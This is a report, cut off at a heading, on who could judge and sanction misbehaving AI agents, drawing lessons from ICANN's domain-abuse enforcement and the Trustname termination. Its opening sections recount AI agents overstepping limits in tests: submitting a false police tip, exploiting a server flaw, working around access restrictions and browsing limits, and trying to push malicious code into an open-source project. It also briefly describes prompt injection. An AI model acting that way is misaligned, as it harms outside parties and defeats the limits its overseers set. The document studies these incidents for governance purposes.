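# Who Should Judge and Sanction Misbehaving AI Agents: Lessons from Domain Name Enforcement

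## AI agents, domain names and the parts of an enforcement system

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as sending messages, making purchases or writing code, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents now fill in forms, post code and use websites without the owners' invitation, and the owners often cannot tell that the visitor is a machine. No agreed body hears complaints about agents or decides what should happen when one causes harm. The domain name system, which lets people type a name such as example.org instead of a string of numbers, has had a comparable problem for decades. Anyone can register a name, some people use names for fraud, and no single government has authority over all of them. Private organisations do much of the policing under contracts with one another. It is unclear how much of that arrangement could work for agents.

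### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia Police Department's website for unsolved murders. Writing as a witness, it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. It made the message up while "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

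Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police, who had not known about it, on 7 October. When the police searched their records, they found that the tip had gone to spam and had never reached a homicide investigator. Officials did not explain why. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, which took 72 days. It took another nine days to tell the city.

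Two days later, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the incidents into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real site, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get past limits in the model's own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026),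 the company is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

A detective who read the tip in July and suspected a machine would not have known where to complain, because the message, as Anthropic later published it, gave no hint of which company's model had written it. A court could have heard a case only if the police could name a defendant. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes its demands. But a subpoena gathers information and does not settle one city's complaint about one form. The White House had chosen to let the companies police themselves. In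 September the heads of the large AI companies signed what President Trump called a "constitution" and described as "morally binding", ABC News reported. In the Philadelphia case, nobody outside Anthropic was in a position to detect the act, judge how serious it was, choose the consequences or write the public account. Anthropic did all of this itself, and seems to have done so candidly.

Ten days after the tip, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more serious case in its own research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI catalogued, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the worst case,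 an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and in a follow-up on 23 October AISI (2026) still reported none.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The behaviour had begun three days before security monitoring flagged odd traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. GitHub, the platform where much of the behaviour took place, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service, then helped AISI remove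 what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. GitHub had written rules and accounts it could apply them to.

### The parties around an agent

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is accountable for what it does. The developer is the company or group that trained the model the agent runs on. Anthropic was both in the Philadelphia case, which made it unusually easy to say who was responsible once the facts were known. In the London tests, AISI was the operator, while Anthropic and OpenAI were the developers. Most commercial agents also have a separate operator and developer. For example, a travel firm may run a booking agent on a model from a company it deals with only through a monthly bill.

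The relying service, on the other side, is a website, platform, payment network or other agent that decides whether to deal with an agent. GitHub is one example. The Philadelphia police tip page was in the same position, but the police had no indication that there was a decision to make.

The difficulty of enforcement depends a good deal on the setting. If one company admits every agent to its platform, it can write the rules, hear complaints and expel offenders, and an injured party at least knows whom to approach. In an open ecosystem, such as the public web, anyone may launch an agent and no single company controls admission. The question of who should judge and sanction agents arises mainly in open ecosystems, because nobody has that job by default.

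### Malice, error and hijacking

An operator may deploy an agent to do harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people behind them, defines such "intentional harm" as damage the operator deployed the agent to cause, as opposed to damage from a legitimate task that went wrong. Its examples include a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only the invented persona, and a single agent that maintains many accounts which look independent. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, also concern people who abused its models. Anthropic argues there that AI inventing new attacks is a smaller danger than attackers using it to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A sanction in such cases has to reach the operator, because shutting down one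 agent achieves little if its owner can quickly start another copy.

An agent may also err when its operator intends nothing improper, as in Philadelphia. Punishing that operator as a fraudster would make no sense. It is more useful to repair the problem by tightening the agent's instructions, reducing its permissions, retraining the model, notifying those affected and compensating them for any loss. The operator may still be at fault. Anthropic's instructions left a gap about forms, and AISI concedes that its own design choices partly enabled what its agents did. An operator has a much weaker excuse if it learns of an error and lets it recur.

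A third party can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the web pages, emails or code it reads. Engineers call this prompt injection, and AISI describes such injections as hidden instructions designed to manipulate AI coding assistants. The operator is then a victim too, so any penalty should fall on the hijacker. Someone still has to stop the agent quickly, because it is dangerous no matter who is to blame. But the stop should be temporary, and whoever imposes it should tell the operator why and let the agent back once the operator has fixed the vulnerability.

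A false tip would look much the same to the police whether it came from a prankster's agent, a careless test or a hijacked assistant. *Who Owns This Agent?* notes that victims of deliberate abuse can see what an agent did but cannot directly trace it to the operator. Even a victim who could identify the operator would lack the operator's instructions and the log of what the agent read and did, which hold most of the evidence that separates malice from error. A body choosing a fitting sanction would need a way to obtain those records, or at least to draw a conclusion when an operator refused to hand them over.

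### Five functions

Any system for enforcing rules, whether a court, a sports league or a payment network, has to identify the responsible party, receive complaints, judge them, impose sanctions and hear appeals.

Identification means finding someone who can be held responsible for the conduct. For agents this takes two steps, because knowing which program sent a message does not reveal who runs it. Several groups have proposed identity schemes to link agents to their operators. Receiving complaints requires an address that a stranger can find and someone who is obliged to reply. The complainant will often have little evidence beyond a message and a time of day.

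Adjudication means deciding whether the conduct broke a rule that already existed and, with agents, whether the cause was malice, error or hijacking. A sanction needs someone with the technical means to carry it out. The two relevant sanctions here are suspension and revocation. Suspension disables a domain name or an agent's registration without deleting it, so it can be undone. Revocation invalidates a credential, such as an agent's certificate, and every service that checks the credential should then reject the agent. Appeals exist because complaints can be mistaken or dishonest. For example, a shop could falsely report a rival's purchasing agent as a fraud in the week before Christmas. If nobody could challenge the suspension until January, the rival would be without its agent over Christmas.

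Designers usually get these functions wrong by building some and forgetting the others. A system that can sanction but cannot hear appeals will tend to over-enforce, and one that collects complaints but cannot act on them will tend to under-enforce. It also matters who holds each function. Anthropic held the first four in the Philadelphia case, and it had an obvious interest in calling the impact minimal, even if that description is accurate.

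Technical work on agents has so far concentrated on part of the list. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes shared protocols and systems outside the agents themselves, much as the web relies on a common protocol for secure connections. This infrastructure would have three functions: attributing actions and other information to agents, their users or other actors; shaping agents' interactions; and detecting and remedying harmful actions. The first function corresponds to identification, and the third covers sanctions and adds detection. The Philadelphia case suggests that detection is important, because nobody complains about a harm they have not noticed. The three functions do not include adjudication or appeal, which are jobs for an institution more than for a protocol. The domain name system has had to build institutions for both.

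### From the holder of a name to ICANN

A domain name is a label that the domain name system translates into a machine's numerical identifier. A charity that wants a name ending in .org goes to a registrar, a company that sells domain names to the public and manages them. By registering the name, the charity becomes the registrant, the person or organisation that holds it, and enters into a contract with the registrar, as ICANN's *Information for Domain Name Registrants* explains. The registrar passes the order to the registry, which operates the top-level domain and keeps the master list of names under it. The registry for .org is Public Interest Registry, a non-profit. Its *Domain Lingo 101* notes that a registry's database also holds information about who has registered each name. The registrant submits later changes to the registrar, which sends them on to the registry, according to ICANN's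 glossary.

Above them is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit that coordinates the domain name system and contracts with registries and registrars. It does not sell names or supply websites. Confusion about websites is common enough that ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* addresses it in the first answer. ICANN is a multistakeholder body, meaning that companies, governments, technical experts and civil society share in making its rules.

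Contracts turn these organisations into an enforcement system. The industry site get.one names the two that matter most for a registrant. A Domain Name Registration Agreement binds the registrant to the registrar's terms, including the duty to supply accurate data and keep it up to date. A Registrar Accreditation Agreement binds the registrant to ICANN. Registries have their own contracts with ICANN and with the registrars that sell their names.

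| Party | What it does | Whose terms it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant | Holds the name | The registrar's |
| Registrar | Sells and manages names | ICANN's and the registry's |
| Registry | Keeps the master list for a top-level domain | ICANN's |
| ICANN | Coordinates the system and accredits registrars | Rules made in its multistakeholder process |

ICANN has no contract with the charity. If the charity's name turns up in a phishing campaign, the registrar or the registry can suspend it, but ICANN does not. ICANN can instead hold the registrar to its accreditation agreement, which gives the registrar duties when it learns of certain technical abuses. Each party answers to the next one up, since the registrant can lose its name and the registrar can lose its accreditation. Many people buy names from resellers, which have no contract with the registry and work under a registrar's credentials.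 ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* states that the registrar remains responsible and accountable for every name its resellers register, so at least on paper, resellers do not create a gap in accountability.

Some parties stand outside it. A web hosting company provides a site's server space and numerical address, and the site's files stay on that server when a registrar suspends the name. Privacy and proxy services let a registrant keep its contact details out of the public directory. This protects dissidents and private bloggers, but it also means that an investigator may need someone else's cooperation even for the first function, identification.

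### Why the comparison suggests itself, and its first limit

The domain name system has three features that an open ecosystem of agents would share. It works across borders, so no single country's courts can police all of it. The bodies that run it are mostly private and act through contracts. It is also open, so newcomers can register a name without first proving good intentions. Such an ecosystem of agents would also attract some of the same people. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, describes in its account of ICANN's October 2025 meeting in Dublin how scammers register names that mimic banks and government agencies, move quickly from one name to the next and hide who owns them. A dishonest operator could do the equivalent of all three with agents.

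People disagree about how far domain name enforcement should go. ICANN defines abuse narrowly and leaves out judgments about content. Some participants in the Dublin meeting described gaps that fraudsters exploit, while others feared that a wider role for ICANN would open the way to censorship and politicise a technical body. The Stimson Center says the multistakeholder model makes the necessary coordination possible in theory but "struggles to operationalize" it at the speed of the scam networks. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to use the same model for AI agents, which work faster than people do.

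The first difference is that an agent acts, while a domain name only points somewhere, and whoever controls what it points to does the harm. Once a registrar suspends the name, a victim who follows the link reaches nothing, and the registrant has to get another name. The page behind a fraudulent name also tends to stay up long enough for an investigator to look at it, whereas Claude's tip was complete the moment it was sent and left the police only an entry among the spam. An agent can also react to a sanction. Anthropic described its own model working around an obstacle instead of stopping, and that persistence would be a problem in an agent that a registry had just tried to switch off. Suspending an agent's registration would keep it away from services that check registrations, but it could carry on everywhere else until somebody stopped the program itself.

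## How a complaint about an abusive domain is handled

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to stop or disrupt certain abuses of domain names once they have good evidence. Registrars already had to publish a contact for complaints, investigate them and respond, but the contract did not explicitly require them to end the abuse. The registrars and registries proposed the change in November 2022 and later voted on it. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, approval needed yes votes from registrars with 90 per cent of the names under management, on a count adjusted to spread the weight more evenly, and abstentions counted as no votes. The companies bound by the rule therefore helped to write it and could have blocked it, and in several places it leaves the decision to them.

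Suppose a bank's customer gets a text message linking to a login page, sees that the address is not the bank's, and wants the page taken down. If the domain name ends in .com, .org or another generic ending, she can complain to its registrar under these rules. Domain names with country endings such as .de follow local rules.

### The registrar's duties

ICANN's *2024 Global Amendment to Registrar Accreditation Agreements* (2023) sets out how registrars must handle abuse reports. Under section 3.18.1, a registrar must publish an email address or web form for these reports on its home page or somewhere easily reached from it. It must confirm receipt to the reporter and take "reasonable and prompt steps to investigate and respond appropriately". Under section 3.18.2, a registrar with "actionable evidence" that someone is using one of its domain names for DNS abuse must promptly do what is "reasonably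 necessary to stop, or otherwise disrupt" that use. The choice of action may depend on the cause and severity of the harm and on the risk of collateral damage.

DNS abuse is a closed list of five harms. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, its guidance on the new duties, defines them roughly as follows:

- Malware is malicious software that runs on a device without the user's consent.
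- A botnet is a collection of infected computers under a remote attacker's control.
- Phishing tricks people into revealing sensitive information such as passwords, through fake messages or copycat websites.
- Pharming redirects people to a fraudulent site without their knowledge, typically by tampering with DNS entries.
- Spam is unsolicited bulk email, and it counts only when it delivers one of the other four.

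The fake login page is phishing, so the duty applies. It would not apply to a defamatory article or a shop selling counterfeit handbags. When the registrars and registries proposed the amendments, they asked that the new rules leave out abuses in website content, and ICANN agreed. A phishing page is also website content, and the registrar has to look at it to check the complaint, but it takes little legal judgment to see that a page imitates a bank's login screen. Deciding whether an article is defamatory is harder, and the answer may differ between countries. A registrar also cannot remove only the offending text, because all it can do is disable the domain name.

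The exclusion limits only the duty to stop the abuse. Section 3.18.1 still requires the registrar to respond appropriately to reports of other illegal activity. If the police or a similar authority in the registrar's own country sends a well-founded report, someone with the power to act must review it within 24 hours under section 3.18.3.

With a closed list, registrars and registrants know in advance what conduct can lead to the loss of a domain name. But the list omits any harm its drafters did not anticipate. The false tip in Philadelphia fits none of the five harms, so a body that used this list for AI agents would have had no duty to act on a complaint from the police.

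### What counts as evidence

Anyone may report abuse, and a registrar's web form must not require a login. The receipt must name the registrar, the domain and the date, so that the reporter can prove she complained. She may need that proof if she goes to ICANN, whose *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting* describes closing complaints from people who could not show that they had gone to the registrar or registry first.

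Evidence is actionable when the information readily available to the registrar lets it reasonably decide whether the abuse is happening. The bank's customer should send the complete web address and a screenshot that shows which bank the page imitates. If she sends only the domain name, the registrar still has to investigate. ICANN expects it to consider what it can reasonably reach, such as the name servers, the activity in the account that holds the domain and the page itself. ICANN encourages registrars to look for abuse without waiting for complaints, but does not require it. Registries must periodically scan their top-level domains for abuse.

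Investigations often stall because the investigator opens the link and sees nothing wrong. eco's *How is DNS Abuse Actually Measured?* (2025) records a webinar at which Sourena Maroofi, the founder of URLAbuse, called collecting evidence the main bottleneck. URLAbuse publishes a blocklist, a list of web addresses it has found to be malicious. Maroofi described campaigns that imitated US road-toll systems and showed the fake page only to visitors from particular states. Other campaigns show their pages only at certain times or on certain kinds of device. An abuse desk on another continent may see a blank page and close the case in good faith. Maroofi thinks blocklist operators are best placed to gather the evidence, because they follow campaigns and know when and from where to look. His argument is plausible, although he has an interest in it as a blocklist operator himself.

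At the same event, Maciej Korczyński, a professor at Grenoble Alpes University who works with the research group KOR Labs, said that if the hosting company removes the page first, the registrar may find too little evidence left to justify suspending the name. The attacker then still has the name and can point it to a new server within seconds.

The NetBeacon Institute runs NetBeacon Reporter, a free service intended to improve abuse reports. Public Interest Registry set up the institute in 2021 as the DNS Abuse Institute. The service's form rejects reports that fall below a basic standard of evidence, as DNS Abuse Institute's *NetBeacon* explains. The service then adds information from outside sources, such as blocklists, and sends the report to the registrar responsible for the name. People who report abuse therefore don't have to find the right registrar, and registrars don't receive complaints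 about names they don't manage. A screenshot is especially valuable because it preserves a page that the registrar may never be able to load.

### Suspending a name

In ICANN's first worked example, a registrar receives a complete report about a page that imitates a large bank. The domain name is five days old, the customer is new, and the name has no public website apart from the login screen. The registrar suspends the name within two business days by setting a status code called clientHold. A registry can do the same with serverHold. Interisle's *Research Methodology* notes that either code removes the name from the zone file, which is the registry's published list of working names. Anyone who follows the link then gets an error.

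| Measure | Who takes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| clientHold | Registrar | The name stops working but stays registered |
| serverHold | Registry | The same |
| Deletion | Registrar or registry | The name disappears and the registration ends |
| Redirection | Usually the registry | Traffic goes to a server under the registry's control |
| Notice to the registrant or web host | Registrar | The name keeps working while its holder or host removes the harmful page |

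Redirecting a domain is mainly useful against botnets, because infected computers then contact a harmless server instead of their controller. For a single phishing domain, a registry can meet its duty by passing the evidence to the registrar.

Suspending a domain name disables everything under it, including email to its addresses and subdomains (names such as shop.example.org that the holder of example.org can create). A registrar cannot switch off one page or one subdomain and leave the rest running.

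ICANN's second example involves a legitimate business rather than a fraudster. Autobrand, an invented car dealership franchise, has held autobrand.tld for three years. The phishing page is on city.autobrand.tld, which seems to belong to one franchisee. The registrar finds that the company's email and the other franchisees' sites depend on the same domain, and concludes that an intruder has probably broken in. It leaves the domain active and gives Autobrand a deadline to remove the page. Suspending the domain would have taken every dealer offline because of a break-in at one of them, and cut off the email Autobrand needed to fix the problem.

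The first name is maliciously registered, meaning that someone bought it to abuse it, and the second is compromised, meaning that its legitimate holder has lost control of part of it. The two phishing pages could be identical, so a registrar has to rely on circumstances such as the age of the name, the customer's history and the amount of ordinary activity around the name. These clues can mislead. Korczyński showed one name that was taken offline and then restored, possibly after the registrant objected, before only the harmful page was removed. Whoever took the name down seems to have mistaken a compromised site for a malicious one.

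The same distinction applies to AI agents, which can be malicious or hijacked. The registrar's clues might carry over too, since an agent that misbehaves after three years of ordinary transactions is more likely to have been hijacked through a vulnerability than to have a criminal owner. But a malicious operator could run an agent honestly for a while so that later abuse looks like a hijacking.

Some names fit neither description. Firebase, a hosting service, lets many customers publish under its own domain names, so a fraudster can put up a page just by opening an account. Suspending the name would also take all the other customers' pages offline, so Firebase has to remove the fraudulent page instead.

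ICANN's examples allow two business days for the bank page and three for Autobrand, but only as illustrations. The contract sets no deadline, and ICANN decides case by case whether a registrar was prompt. The negotiators considered fixed measures and times but rejected them because they feared disproportionate action against compromised names and delay in cases that needed a faster response. That reasoning is convincing for Autobrand but less so for the bank page, because most phishing and malware attacks last no more than 24 hours and some last only two hours, according to the DNS Research Federation's *Abuse Mitigation*. A registrar that took the full two business days in ICANN's example could suspend the name after the attacker had finished with it.

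### Which names go offline, and why

Estimates of how many abusive names go offline, and how soon, depend on what researchers count. The NetBeacon Institute also runs a measurement project called MAP, and KOR Labs does the technical work. KOR Labs collects names from four blocklists, discards link shorteners, file-sharing sites and others that nobody should suspend, and separates malicious names from compromised ones. It then checks each name repeatedly for 30 days.

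The DNS Research Federation, a non-profit research body, counts more narrowly. On 1 November 2024 its system showed that registrars and registries had dealt with fewer than 10 per cent of reports within 24 hours, up from about 3 per cent at the start of September. The figure is low partly because of how the Federation counted:

- The Federation looked only for measures by registrars and registries, and ignored pages that hosting companies had removed.
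- Its reports included compromised sites and pages on shared services, which a registrar often should not suspend.
- It focused on the first day, where NetBeacon allows a month.

The Federation chose 24 hours partly because it believed the new contracts required review within that time, but they set that limit only for reports from public authorities. Its count is also flawed in the registrars' favour because it treats a name that has passed its expiry date as a success.

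NetBeacon's broader count does not show who took a name down, because MAP counts a name as mitigated once the harm has stopped, whoever stopped it. Holds are easy to attribute because the registrar sets clientHold and the registry sets serverHold. Other changes are harder to attribute. In NetBeacon Institute's *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (2026), Graeme Bunton gives the example of a web server that refuses access. The host may have suspended the account, or the site may be blocking visitors from the researcher's location. If a name's servers change, the registrant may have moved the site or someone else may have disabled it. Fraudsters may also drop a name after a few hours and use the next one. The order of the checks also matters, because the researchers may credit whichever change their tools detect first.

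ICANN publishes figures on the complaints it receives, and its dashboard now separates allegations from actionable cases. CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* points out that a rise in either could reflect more reporting rather than more abuse or better enforcement. This makes it hard to say how much the 2024 amendments have achieved.

One experiment tested whether reporting a domain gets it taken offline sooner. As part of a larger study that ICANN funded, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, used NetBeacon Reporter to notify 22 registrars of 768 phishing domains. Those domains stayed online for an average of 70 minutes after they appeared on a blocklist, compared with 61 minutes for domains the researchers had not reported. The researchers suggest that registrars already subscribe to good abuse feeds, or that other people were reporting the same domains.

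Reports may still be useful. The study included only names that a registrar or registry had disabled within a month, so it could not show whether a report makes a slow registrar act at all. It also used blocklists from August 2023 to January 2024, before the new duties took effect.

### What attracts abusers to a registrar

INFERMAL mainly examined why malicious names cluster at certain registrars and top-level domains. Nosyk and colleagues started with 108,000 domains from three phishing blocklists. To exclude compromised sites, they kept only names that were less than 90 days old when listed and that a registrar or registry then disabled. They matched 14,474 of these to daily records of prices and services at 31 registrars.

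The researchers also tested the registrars' own checks by opening accounts and trying to buy suspicious names, stopping just before payment. Only two registrars blocked names such as "facebook-login-page". Another registrar automatically suggested that name for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

The first of two statistical models estimated the number of malicious domains for each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and top-level domain. It used negative binomial regression, a method for counts in which a few cases are far larger than the rest. In this model, a one-unit increase in a feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected count by *e* to the power *b*. The coefficient for a dollar of discount was 0.40, so the expected count rises by about 49 per cent with each extra dollar.

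| Feature | Associated change in malicious domains |
|---|---|
| API for registering names or creating accounts | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| One more dollar of discount | +49% |
| Registrar accepts cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Registration price one dollar lower | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |
| Registrar accepts bank transfers | −74% |
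| Free security certificate | −81% |

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software register domain names without a person filling in forms. A 401 per cent increase means about five times as many malicious domains. The result makes sense, because a fraudster who loses names within hours needs a steady supply of new ones. Limits such as one discounted name per customer do little if software can also open new accounts.

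The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. The model's 14 features do not include registrar size, so large registrars that happen to offer an API could account for part of the API effect. Free web hosting was available for only 254 of the malicious registrations. The result for free certificates is also hard to interpret as deterrence, since phishing sites commonly use them. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that the API figure is a correlation and does not establish a cause.

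The second model compared the malicious names with about 15,400 benign ones to see which features attract abusers more than honest customers. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by only 1.3 per cent, and restrictions lowered them by about 19 per cent. Price and payment method did not clearly distinguish the two groups. ICANN reports that phishing names cost $4.71 on average and benign ones $8.62, but many honest customers also buy cheap names. These smaller figures are more relevant to anyone deciding whether to restrict a service, because a restriction affects every customer.

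The speed of suspension had almost no association with which registrars abusers chose. Nosyk and colleagues think that even a short time online can yield enough passwords to cover the price of the name. Prompt suspension still protects people who would have clicked later, but it does not seem to drive fraudsters to another registrar. Checks before registration look more promising, although their success depends on how well they are done. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require proof of identity, but ICANN describes abuse as low in .dk, while .cn remains among the most abused top-level domains. Criminals can also use a stolen identity to pass such checks.

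ICANN's policy-making bodies have begun to consider these findings. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN, describes their progress as of June 2026. One working group is considering whether a registrar that finds a malicious name should have to check the other names linked to the same customer, and hopes to publish an initial report by February 2027. A second group, which had not yet formed, will consider limits on API access for new customers. Both ideas focus on the customer who keeps buying names rather than on the single name. A registry of agents would similarly need to look beyond the individual agent to its operator.

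## How ICANN disciplines registrars that ignore abuse

The bank's customer can complain to ICANN's Contractual Compliance department if the registrar ignores her report. ICANN cannot suspend the name, but it can ask the registrar to explain how it handled the report and, if its failures are serious enough, end its accreditation. A registrar without accreditation cannot sell names under .com, .org or any other generic ending.

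### From a private inquiry to termination

ICANN's public breach notices include a dated record of the steps it took beforehand. ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), dated 10 June and addressed to Fewmoretaps, an Estonian registrar trading as Trustname.com, records how ICANN handled one group of reports. ICANN emailed a first compliance notice on 17 April and gave the registrar a week to reply. It judged the reply insufficient and sent an escalated notice on 29 April, then a follow-up on 27 May. On 9 June it checked whether the registrar was breaking other rules, and the next day it declared a breach, 54 days after the first email.

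| Step | What happens | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance notice | ICANN asks for records and an explanation, usually within about a week | No |
| Escalated notice | ICANN repeats the demand more formally | No |
| Remediation plan | The registrar commits to changing how it handles reports | No |
| Notice of breach | ICANN lists the violations and gives the registrar 21 days to cure them | Yes |
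| Termination | The registrar loses its accreditation about two weeks later | Yes |
| Transfer | ICANN moves the registrar's names to another registrar | Yes |

ICANN is less patient with a registrar that has broken a remediation plan. In the other three cases in the June notice, ICANN began with an escalated notice because Trustname had already promised to fix the same failings.

To cure a breach, a registrar mostly has to document what went wrong and what it has changed. ICANN asked Trustname for its records of the investigations, the date of each change to its procedures and a method for measuring whether the changes worked. Suspending the reported names was not enough, because the contract requires prompt action and Trustname had repeatedly acted only after ICANN contacted it.

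ICANN can terminate a registrar that misses the deadline or commits at least three "fundamental and material" breaches within 12 months. The contract also allows termination for crimes by a registrar's officers. In 2008 ICANN terminated the registrar EstDomains after an Estonian court convicted its then president of credit card fraud, money laundering and document forgery (CircleID, *ICANN*, 2008). The court had already established the facts in that case, but ICANN has to establish them itself when a registrar neglects abuse reports.

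When ICANN terminates a registrar's accreditation, the registrar's customers keep their domain names. ICANN moves all the names to a "gaining registrar", which the outgoing registrar may propose or ICANN may choose competitively. Registrants pay nothing extra and expiry dates stay the same, according to NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), although the new registrar may block transfers elsewhere for the first 60 days. This protects honest customers, but any fraudsters keep their names too, and the new registrar has to find them. A body that withdrew the accreditation of a company registering AI agents would face a similar problem. Disabling every agent the company had registered would punish honest operators, while transferring them all would let dishonest ones keep operating.

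### The Trustname case

Trustname was a small registrar, with fewer than 1,500 names under generic endings. Its contract with ICANN dates from 12 January 2024, and it advertised itself as "bulletproof". In *Latest news of the domain name industry* (2026), the journalist Kevin Murphy reports that Trustname said it served businesses that often faced false or bad-faith abuse reports. It promised to act only in extreme cases, and said it would want court orders from the United States, Estonia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, where it or its privacy services were based. NetBeacon adds that customers who had seriously broken Trustname's rules could move their names to another registrar instead of losing them.

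Trustname's help page defined abuse more broadly than ICANN did. It listed phishing and malware, but also illegal drug sales and other harms that registrars have no contractual duty to stop. But ICANN found that Trustname had closed some reports without investigation because the person reporting used a free email service, and had dismissed others for "lack of evidence" without explaining what was missing. Trustname put a remediation plan into effect on 16 February 2026.

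Trustname's failures continued. In one case it told the person reporting malware that it had closed the report because of an invalid "support code", then told ICANN that it had investigated. In another, it confirmed that a customer had registered a name to spread malware and that suspending the name would harm nobody else. But it then warned the customer that a suspension could follow within three business days, and advised being "fully ready for domain migration". ICANN included these cases in its breach notice of 10 June, which set a deadline of 1 July.

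ICANN's second notice, of 26 June, concerned domain names that imitated banks and a tax agency. The evidence included screenshots of the fraudulent login pages, but Trustname asked for material the original reports already contained. Trustname suspended the names several weeks later, after ICANN contacted it. It admitted that it had not acted promptly and described some new measures. ICANN replied that it could not tell how these differed from the previous ones.

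The third case began with a report on 1 July, Trustname's deadline for curing the first breach. Trustname had all the information it needed by 2 July, but took until 11 July to confirm that the domain name was being used for phishing and to steal payment card details. It told ICANN that it had suspended the name with clientHold that day. Two days later the name was still active. Trustname said it had removed the hold by mistake and had now restored it, but the name stayed active until ICANN wrote again. Trustname partly blamed the delay on staff reviewing reports in order of arrival, although it had already told ICANN that it was giving phishing and malware priority. ICANN sent its third notice on 16 July.

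ICANN could catch the false statements about the hold because anyone can look up whether a domain name is active. A supervisor of agent registries would need something equivalent, such as a public record of suspended registrations, so that it didn't have to rely on what each registry reported.

ICANN sent Trustname a fourth notice on 26 August and terminated its contract the next day, citing its failure to cure earlier breaches and the number of breaches within a year. The termination took effect on 11 September. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that the median share of Trustname's names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7 per cent in January to about 10 per cent in August. For a registrar with 1,500 names, that would be a rise from about 10 names to 150. These reports don't prove that the names were used for phishing,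 and the share would also rise if honest customers left. Still, it kept rising while Trustname was introducing its supposed improvements.

NetBeacon calls this the first termination for DNS abuse and says it shows that the 2024 amendments "have teeth". That is fair, but ICANN was slow to use them. It could have started the termination process after 1 July and had declared three breaches by 16 July, but it then waited another six weeks. The case was also unusually easy to decide, because Trustname repeatedly admitted acting late and confirmed some of the worst abuse itself. ICANN has yet to show how it would treat a registrar that answered promptly and argued in good faith that the evidence was too weak.

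### What the enforcement figures show

In May 2026 ICANN said that it had not yet terminated any registrar for breaching the abuse duties. From April 2024 to April 2026, it received nearly 38,000 complaints of all kinds and opened about 530 investigations into DNS abuse. Roughly 66 per cent of the investigations ended with the abuse stopped. ICANN also issued four breach notices under the abuse duties during this period, including notices to the registrars Aceville in September 2024 and Ultahost in February 2025.

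The larger number includes complaints about other subjects, so it does not show that ICANN ignored nearly 99 per cent of abuse complaints. Many complaints are also invalid, meaning that they fall outside the contracts. Jamie Hedlund, who heads the compliance department and signed the Trustname notices, puts the invalid share at 93.8 per cent in April 2026 in *Contractual Compliance Report* (Hedlund, 2026), compared with an average of 89.1 per cent over the previous 12 months. ICANN received 4,420 new abuse complaints that April, more than four times the monthly average of the previous year. It is now contacting people who repeatedly submit large numbers of invalid or incomplete complaints, publishing instructions and automating some of the processing. A body hearing complaints about AI agents should expect a similar volume, especially if agents can also write the complaints.

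These numbers lend some support to Trustname's claim that registrars receive many bad reports. But a sincere, accurate complaint can still fall outside ICANN's contracts, and a high proportion of poor complaints does not excuse a registrar for delaying action on a valid one.

The number of investigations is also a poor guide to how much abuse ICANN has affected. One case that began with 92 domain names led to more than 450,000, while another might concern a single page. According to the GAC briefing, ICANN's Board has warned against judging the 2024 amendments by compliance figures alone, because the department sees only the abuse that reaches it as cases. The same warning applies to the favourable figures. Two thirds of investigations ended with the abuse stopped, but that figure does not show how long the abuse had lasted by then.

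### The charge of under-enforcement

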